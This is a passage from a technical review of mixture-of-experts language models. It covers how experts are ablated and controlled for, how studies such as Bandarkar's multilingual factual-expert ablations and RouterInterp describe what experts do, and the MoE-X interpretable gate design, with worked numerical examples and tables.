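Rescaling can also lower accuracy. Some softmax gates, including those of the open models OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, don't rescale the chosen weights. If an analyst deletes experts from such a model and recomputes the softmax over the rest, the remaining experts get larger weights than they had in training. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) deleted half the experts in every layer and compared recomputing the softmax with keeping the weights the intact gate would have given. Recomputing lowered average accuracy by a further 3.4 points in OLMoE and 4.7 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Granite and Moonlight, which were trained with rescaling, rescaling over the remaining experts gave better results, by 2.1 and 1.7 points. An ablation should therefore rescale the weights only if the model was trained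 that way.

### Facts that a model knows only in some languages

Bandarkar and colleagues used gate weights to find the experts behind particular facts, then switched those experts off. A language model can often answer a question in some languages but not in others, and their method relies on this difference. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B factual questions from three collections, with 383 questions in 12 languages, 250 in 31 and 150 in 42. One question was about which species is usually first associated with making stone tools (*Homo habilis*). GLM answered 482 of the questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, and Qwen did so for 419.

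For each question and language, the researchers averaged every expert's gate weight over all the tokens of the prompt and answer, counting it as zero whenever the expert did not run. They then subtracted the expert's average weight for that language, so that an expert that handles Bengali in general would not be mistaken for one specific to a question about stone tools. For the same reason, they left out the first and last few layers, where routing depends heavily on the language. They also excluded the roughly 5% of experts that ranked near the top on many different questions.

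The next step was a Mann–Whitney U test for each expert. This test compares every right-answer language with every wrong-answer language and counts how often the expert's weight is higher for the right-answer language. An expert passed if a count that high would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. With 12 languages and only one right answer, no expert can pass, because even the best possible result has a one in 12 probability (about 8%) of occurring by chance. With two right answers, that probability falls to one in 66 (about 1.5%), so an expert can pass.

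The layers tested contained about 4,500 of GLM's experts, so more than 200 could pass by chance on a single question. The researchers therefore also required the median weight in the right-answer languages to exceed the median in the wrong-answer languages by a set amount. They kept at most 25 experts per question.

Finally, they switched off all the experts identified for a question at once and asked it again in every language. As controls, they switched off the experts identified for a different question, or the same number of random experts:

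| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions tested | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts switched off | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Right answers lost, identified experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost, another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers corrected, identified experts | 3.9% | 3.4% |
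| Wrong answers corrected, random experts | 3.9% | 3.2% |

This is good evidence that differences in gate weight can be used to find experts that matter for a particular answer. The shuffled questions are the more informative control because they show that the identified experts were not just needed for factual questions in general. GLM could no longer answer 69 of its 381 questions in any language.

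Some of the 48.0% may come from removing experts with high weights, regardless of what those experts contributed, and the controls don't rule this out. The identified experts had to have unusually high weights on the question, while random experts, or experts identified for another question, may hardly have run on it. Switching off these control experts would then remove much less of the layers' output. A stricter control would switch off other experts from the same layers with similar weights on the same question.

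The corrected answers, which Bandarkar and colleagues call spurious gains, exceeded the 1–2% variation they saw between ordinary runs. These gains suggest that the model sometimes reaches the right answer by another route when its usual one is blocked. Other routes could also preserve answers that were already right, in which case the test would miss experts that normally matter. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes this more plausible, because it trains a gate on alternative sets of experts that give a lower loss than the gate's own choice. But random ablation corrected GLM's wrong answers just as often, so the gains probably reflect disruption in general. GLM started with more wrong answers than right ones, so random ablation corrected about 265 answers and spoiled only about 190.

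When the researchers raised the identified experts' logits instead, the model did not recover facts it had failed to produce. They suggest that, in the languages where the model fails, earlier layers may not supply something the experts require. The method worked less well when the researchers repeated it on one collection using 11 English paraphrases of each question instead of translations. GLM lost 34.5% of its right answers, compared with 50.1% with translations, and Qwen lost 18.2%, compared with 34.5%.

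### Comparing the two models' gates

After trying several thresholds for the difference in median weight, Bandarkar and colleagues chose 0.01 for GLM and 0.005 for Qwen. Lower thresholds let too many experts through, and higher ones let too few through. The researchers think the models' gates are a likely reason the thresholds differ. GLM has a normalised sigmoid gate, and Qwen has a rescaled softmax gate.

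The gate with more even weights needed the higher cut-off. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that being chosen more often can raise an expert's average weight more when the weights are even. If eight experts share the weight evenly, each gets 0.125, so being chosen for an additional 8% of the tokens raises an expert's average by 0.01. If a softmax gate gives its lowest-ranked chosen expert only 0.03, being chosen in that position for an additional 8% of the tokens adds 0.0024.

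To switch an expert off, the researchers lower its logit to the lowest in the layer for that token. This preserves the ratios among the surviving weights in both Qwen and GLM, because the softmax denominator cancels when Qwen's weights are rescaled. In the top-2 example, lowering the first expert's logit to −1 or to minus a million gives the other two the same weights, 0.73 and 0.27. The weights themselves change in both models because a different set of experts now shares the total. The researchers write in the appendix that the ratios shift slightly in Qwen but not in GLM. This error follows from their earlier mistake about rescaled softmax weights.

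GLM's higher success rate is not evidence that sigmoid gates are easier to interpret, because GLM is also more than three times as large as Qwen, was trained differently and had more experts switched off per question. The two models also answered different sets of questions. The number of experts switched off doesn't fully explain the difference. On the 42-language collection it was almost equal (24.0 and 22.8), yet GLM still lost 47.5% of its right answers and Qwen 37.6%.

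GLM also has a shared expert, which Qwen lacks. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that removing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than removing a routed one, and that shared experts made early and middle layers less sensitive to random routing. This suggests that GLM should depend less on its routed experts, so some other difference must outweigh the shared expert's effect. Testing the gate's effect would require two models that differ only in their gates.

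### Why an ablation can find nothing

GLM kept 52% of its right answers even with about 20 experts switched off. Smaller ablations often have almost no effect. *From Observation to Intervention* tested five layers in each of three models. At 200 positions per layer, the researchers zeroed the active expert with the highest gate weight and, separately, the one with the lowest. Removing the higher-weighted expert did clearly more damage in only one of the 15 layers, OLMoE's last, where the average difference was still small, at 0.23 standard deviations. With so few positions, the experiment could have missed small effects in the other layers.

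In one of these models, Qwen1.5-MoE, removing experts with higher weights changed the layer's output more (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74). The weights therefore contained information about the layer, but much of the change did not carry through to the prediction.

The researchers also removed the highest-weighted experts one after another from OLMoE, which runs eight per token. In the five early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight from a single layer raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% drop. As with the super experts, the average understates the effect on a few tokens. Most tokens were barely affected even in the last layer, but for the worst-affected 5% the loss rose by more than 2.6, which cuts the probability by over 90%.

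*UniPool* (2026) reports similar redundancy in Qwen3-30B-A3B and two other models. Replacing the learned gate with random selection in one layer in the deeper half of a model lowered average accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. But a single expert can still strongly affect a prediction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, zeroing one expert on a prompt about a patient's serious diagnosis cut the probability of the word "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

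Experts with low gate weights aren't necessarily redundant either. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks on 82 simple cognitive tasks, with gate weights that summed to 1 in each layer. Blocking every expert with a weight below 0.025 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%. This blocked experts in all three layers at every time step, so the drop doesn't show that any one of them was vital. Networks trained with low-weighted experts randomly switched off were much more robust, losing only about 10 points from a starting accuracy of about 86%. How much a model relies on low-weighted experts therefore depends partly on its training.

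### Choosing a fair comparison

Random experts are a useful control for general disruption, but they may differ from the chosen expert in how often they run and how large their outputs are. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) compared experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with controls matched on one or the other of these properties. In each of 16 middle layers, the researchers forced the model to use an expert associated with religion. Religious words became 3.7 times as probable as with experts matched for frequency of use, and 6.6 times as probable as with experts matched for output size. On a second list of words, the ratio was 7.4 with the frequency-matched experts but 1.5 with the size-matched ones, so some of the effect may come from output size.

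However, removing one such expert that the model had selected itself, from one layer, had no clear effect compared with a control matched for output size. The probability of religious words fell by 0.09 percentage points more than with the control (95% interval: a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24). The combined effect of 16 experts therefore does not show that the model needs any one of them. Conversely, Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that a model needed but that could not produce an answer when boosted. Athmaram and colleagues also tested clock times, but the model already gave the expected kind of token a probability of 99.98%, which left almost no room to detect further support for it.

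### Removing experts one at a time or together

Switching experts off one at a time can understate the combined importance of redundant experts. Suppose a normalised gate gives two identical experts, each with an output of 4, weights of 0.3, and gives a third expert with an output of zero a weight of 0.4. The layer's output is 2.4. Removing either copy lowers it by only 0.69, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, but removing both lowers it by 2.4, more than three times as much. When contributions cancel, the same test can overstate the experts' combined importance. If two experts under a plain sigmoid gate contribute 3 and −3, removing either changes the output by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

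*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports both kinds of test in a language model with about 260 experts. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-contributing expert. In one layer, removing the third expert lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing all the others made little difference.

Pruning results also suggest that combinations of experts matter. Tseng and colleagues extended the REAP score with a term for each pair of experts that run together, based on the product of the lengths of their contributions. In GLM-4.5-Air, these pair terms were on average a third as large as the terms for single experts. When they removed 40–50% of the experts, their method scored higher than REAP in every test on agentic programming tasks, by 2.8 points on average. Like REAP, the method ignores the directions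 of the contributions.

For one token in one Kimi K3 layer, the 16 selected experts form 120 pairs and 65,535 non-empty groups. An analyst can't test every group, but can start with experts that have similar outputs or often run together.

### Choosing what replaces the expert

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, since it need not be neutral for the model. A common alternative is the component's average output over other inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also compares replacing the output with the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input and with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

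Replacing an expert with its average output $\mu_i$ while keeping the weights fixed changes the layer's output by $g_i(E_i-\mu_i)$. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.3 always returns the vector (5, 0). Zeroing it changes the output by 1.5, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the expert contributes a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Zeroing is therefore the relevant test for deciding whether to delete the expert, while replacing it with its average is the relevant test for explaining why the model treats two inputs differently.

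*MoNE* (2025), a pruning method, uses the average because no other constant has a smaller expected squared error. Ali and colleagues compared this with rerouting tokens to the surviving experts. They deleted the same half of each model's experts every time and measured average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Intact | Average output | Rerouted, weights scaled as in training | Rerouted, other scaling |
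| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 66.8% | 49.1% | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2% | 59.8% | 61.2% | 56.5% |
| Moonlight | 71.5% | 60.2% | 60.1% | 58.4% |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same experts appear to contribute 6 points or nearly 11, depending on how the researchers handled their removal. The choice of task matters even more. With a quarter of the experts replaced by their averages, the three models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5–65% of their scores on school mathematics and at most 17% on programming.

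### Tracking changes in later layers

Removing an expert changes the input to every later layer, whose gates may then choose different experts. Those experts may repair the damage or add to it. A test confined to one layer can't detect these later effects. For example, one experiment in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) changes a gate's input and records whether its top two experts change, but doesn't run later layers on the new selection. It therefore measures the gate's sensitivity but not the effect on the answer.

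*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) instead removes part of the experts' input in one OLMoE layer and compares the effect with that of removing 32 control directions. It holds that layer's expert selection and weights fixed, so the effect there comes from the changed input and not from a different choice of experts. Later layers run normally.

To measure rerouting in later layers, an analyst can run the ablation twice, once normally and once with those layers forced to use the experts and weights they used before the ablation. If the forced run shows much more damage, rerouting was compensating for the missing expert, and if it shows much less, rerouting was adding to the damage. The forced run may give those experts inputs for which the gate would not have chosen them, so interpreting the difference requires the same comparison with a matched control expert.

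## Describing what each expert does

An ablation can show that a model relies on expert 17, but an auditor also needs to know what it does. Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts across its layers, too many for people to examine one by one. Researchers therefore use language models to write and test descriptions of the experts.

### Writing and scoring a description

Researchers usually record one expert's gate weights over a large sample of text and collect the passages where its weight was highest. A language model, the explainer, then describes what these passages have in common. A second language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which new passages the expert ran on.

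The usual measure of success is F1, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of the true positives that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 depends heavily on the mix of test passages. Suppose a scorer correctly accepts 90% of the passages in which the expert ran and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. With 10 passages of each kind, it accepts nine correctly and two wrongly, so its F1 is 0.86. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it accepts an average of 13.5 correctly and 17 wrongly, and its F1 falls to 0.59. A scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on the unbalanced one.

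Top-k routing suits this procedure because an expert either ran on a token or didn't, although some negatives may be tokens for which the expert narrowly missed selection. With dense routing, every expert runs on every token, so there are no negatives unless the researcher sets a cut-off and counts only weights above it as positive. A sensible cut-off for a softmax gate may be useless for a normalised sigmoid gate. Alternatively, the scorer can rate how well each passage fits the description, and the researcher can correlate the ratings with the weights.

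*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used a graded test on reward models with 20 experts and dense softmax weights. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues described experts and measured their purity using the prompts that gave each expert its highest weights. But the gate takes only the prompt as input, so its weights show which prompts an expert handles, not which responses it scores higher. The new method ranks examples by the expert's gate weight multiplied by the difference between its scores for the two responses.

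The resulting descriptions had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.42 on two data sets, compared with 0.26 and 0.34 for descriptions based on weights. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two methods used models trained with different penalties and their descriptions were scored on predicting different quantities. When Wang and colleagues applied both rankings to the same model, the expert agreed with the whole model on 93% of the examples chosen by contribution and 78% of those chosen by weight. Some of that gap is to be expected, since an expert with a large contribution helps to determine the model's preference. Removing the expert changed that preference about equally often in the two sets of examples (7.9% and 8.3%).

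A description can also be accurate without distinguishing one expert from another. On one data set, three of the 20 experts received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

### One sentence per expert

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, described every expert in selected layers of three language models, about 1,100 experts in all:

| Model | Experts chosen per token | Share chosen | Shared experts | Layers described |
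| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | None | 8 of 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 2 | 3 of 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | None | 3 of 48 |

For each expert, they ranked passages by the greatest length of the expert's contribution at any token, $g_i(x)\|E_i(x)\|$, instead of by gate weight alone. They kept the top 40 of about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens. The explainer received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. The scorer judged 10 of the remaining passages and 10 passages associated with other experts in the same layer.

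Most experts' descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and its description scored a perfect 1.0. Another expert mainly completes terms from role-playing games, and its description scored 0.82. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual words.

Some failures came from overly narrow descriptions. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the explainer's 20 passages contained "i.e.", so the explainer wrote a description about completing abbreviations. The expert also helped to complete file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle". The scorer's positive predictions were all correct, but it found only 30% of the actual positives.

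Scores were highest for Qwen3, the most sparsely routed of the three models, with many above 0.9. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that sparser routing makes experts easier to describe. But the models also differ in size, depth, training data and the use of shared experts, and three models are too few to separate these factors. The study also does not vary the activation function, so it provides no evidence on whether softmax or sigmoid gates make experts easier to describe.

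A separate test on 12 models supports the link with sparsity. Herbst and colleagues measured how well single hidden units could detect 58 concepts, such as nouns or fractions in LaTeX. Units inside experts did better than units in ordinary dense blocks, especially in the more sparsely routed models. But for each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE's experts have about a million hidden units in total, compared with about 350,000 in the dense OLMo-7B, so OLMoE had more chances to contain a good match.

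Herbst and colleagues also tested descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to trigger them. In most cases, the expert was among the layer's top eight contributors to the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the expert ran and supported the word. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an average OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens anyway. The test shows that the descriptions can predict selection in new sentences, but it would take an ablation to show that the model needs the expert.

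### Experts with several unrelated jobs

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a single theme seldom explains when an expert runs. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few of them. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as words for bruises or names of electronic components.

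There are far more of these narrow topics than experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a gate groups the topics. Under the domain hypothesis, an expert's topics are related, so a medical expert would handle anatomy, diseases and procedures. Under the superposed hypothesis, an expert handles a mixture of largely unrelated topics.

They give two arguments for expecting mixtures. One is that features that are often active on the same token would interfere with each other if they shared hidden units inside an expert, while features that rarely occur together can share them safely. An expert could therefore handle both spices and instructions in C code, a combination that Lasy and colleagues found.

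The other argument is that a load-balancing penalty pushes the gate to spread each subject over many experts when a training batch contains text on only a few subjects. DeepSeek found that experts specialised more by subject with the bias method than with a penalty, which fits this argument. But the argument is weaker for a model like OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens would normally cover many subjects, unless the penalty balanced smaller parts of each batch separately.

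To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the features that most affect whether each expert runs. They started from the expert's margin, which is its logit minus the logit it has to beat to be selected:

$$m_i(x)=z_i(x)-\tau_i(x)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. If the logits are 3, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts run, expert 2 has a margin of 1 and expert 3 has a margin of −1. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature raised an expert's margin on the tokens where the expert ran, then subtracted the same estimate for the tokens where it didn't run.

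They then sorted the descriptions of each expert's top 20 features into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features covered an average of 11.3 topics in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. Random assignment to 50 equally common topics would give 16.6, so each expert's features covered many topics but were somewhat more related than expected by chance.

The experts' exact position between these two extremes is uncertain. With 50 topics, even a coherent medical expert might cover several, so a score of 1 is too strict a test of the domain hypothesis. The random figure would be lower if some topics were much more common than others, and the experts would then look closer to random. Drawing random sets of 20 features from the same dictionary would give a better comparison.

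A broader test also found little specialisation by domain. Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on 16 types of text, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. Some experts clearly favoured code or scientific papers, but most received each type in about the same proportion as it appeared overall.

### Descriptions built from features

RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues propose, gives the explainer passages grouped by feature, using the top 45 features for each expert. The feature is active in every passage in its group, but the expert runs on only some of them, and the explainer is shown the contrast. The explainer then writes one description covering all the distinct patterns. One expert's description includes physical injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components.

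The test used 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't, close to the share of tokens an average expert receives in these models. The F1 scores, averaged over experts and layers, were:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

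RouterInterp scored highest in every layer tested, but a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing undescribed. Its descriptions also get longer as it uses more features. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised the score by only 0.03.

On 150 passages, the scorer agreed with human raters 86% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with one another (81%). The scorer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the modest scores.

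On gpt-oss-20b, describing the passages with the highest gate weights gave an F1 of 0.42, slightly better than Herbst and colleagues' method, which also uses output length. This is unsurprising because the length of an expert's output doesn't directly affect whether the gate selects it.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The gap between scores above 0.8 and scores of 0.3 to 0.6 looks like a contradiction, but the tests were very different. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages. Lasy and colleagues report precision and recall for three kinds of description of gpt-oss-20b's experts, which allows a rough estimate of how each would score on a balanced test:

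| What the explainer saw | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Estimated F1, balanced test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common word pairs | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Passages with high gate weights | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Passages grouped by feature | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from averages over experts. It suggests that the balance of the test accounts for a large part of the gap. That balance could also change which method scores best, because a balanced test penalises broad descriptions less for false positives.

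The choice of positive passages probably matters too. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each description using the 40 passages, out of about 62,500, in which the expert contributed most. If one pattern dominates those passages, a description of it will score well even if the expert does many other things in other passages. Lasy and colleagues drew their positives from all the passages in which the expert ran, and their scorer required a closer match. Under these conditions, 19% of the OLMoE descriptions written with Herbst and colleagues' method scored zero because they were too narrow.

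Lasy and colleagues sorted the inputs that lead to an expert's selection. Herbst and colleagues also considered what the expert's output does. To compare the two, they grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far an expert's tokens differ from the layer's average. The bracket-closing expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted. An expert can therefore receive a wide mixture of inputs and still do something fairly specific with them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that are similar or inputs that need similar processing.

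So the measurements are compatible, although the broader conclusions partly conflict. One sentence can often describe what an expert does when it is most active, but it is a poor guide to everything the expert does. Such a description may be enough for someone investigating a single large contribution, while deciding whether an expert is safe to delete requires knowing its other roles too. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often runs on Spanish text will still have many other roles.

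Scoring the same descriptions on passages from every level of contribution, from the strongest to the weakest, could settle the remaining disagreement. If scores fell sharply for passages below the top few per cent, that would confirm that the one-sentence descriptions cover only the experts' strongest contributions.

### A gate that favours sparse experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to design a model that is easier to describe. The experts in their model, MoE-X, use ReLU, which sets a hidden unit to zero whenever its input is negative. The gate favours experts that it estimates will have few active hidden units. The idea is that a unit is easier to describe if it responds only to a narrow set of inputs.

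Counting the active units directly would mean running every expert, so the gate estimates their number from each expert's first layer. For every entry $x_i$ of the input, the gate calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the weights that connect it to the expert's hidden units. If these weights behaved like independent draws from normal distributions, the input to a hidden unit would have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

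$$m=\sum_i\mu_ix_i,\qquad s^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2x_i^2$$

The estimated share of active units is then $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gate uses this share to set the expert's logit:

$$z=-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)=1-2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

The gate selects the two experts with the highest logits and weights their outputs with a softmax over those two logits. If it predicts that 10% of one expert's units and 30% of the other's will be active, their logits are 0.8 and 0.4 and their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. Since the logits always lie between −1 and 1, neither weight can exceed 0.88. A higher weight means that the gate predicts a smaller share of active units, and it doesn't measure how much the expert contributes.

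Yang and colleagues measured interpretability with models that read records of chess games, because the true position of the pieces is known. There are 768 possible facts about a position, such as "a white knight is on this square". The coverage score is the average, over all these facts, of the F1 score of the hidden unit that best detects each one. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only units that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact. Both scores evaluate hidden units inside the experts, so they do not show whether a whole expert is easier to describe.

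Yang and colleagues tested the two design changes separately and together:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new gate only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ReLU experts produced nearly all of the improvement in reconstruction over an ordinary mixture of experts. The new gate added only 0.011, though it cut the average number of active units from about 313 to 166. The result also depended on starting from a trained dense model. When trained from scratch, MoE-X scored 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below a dense model with extra training (0.674).

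The loss in performance was small and inconsistent. Yang and colleagues compared small and medium versions of MoE-X with standard mixtures of experts on four collections of ordinary text. MoE-X had higher (worse) perplexity in five of the eight comparisons and lower perplexity in three. On one collection, the small MoE-X scored 19.42 against the standard model's 18.36, while the medium version scored 14.78 against 15.43. MoE-X beat dense GPT-2 models in all eight comparisons, but it used about 50% more parameters per token than they did.
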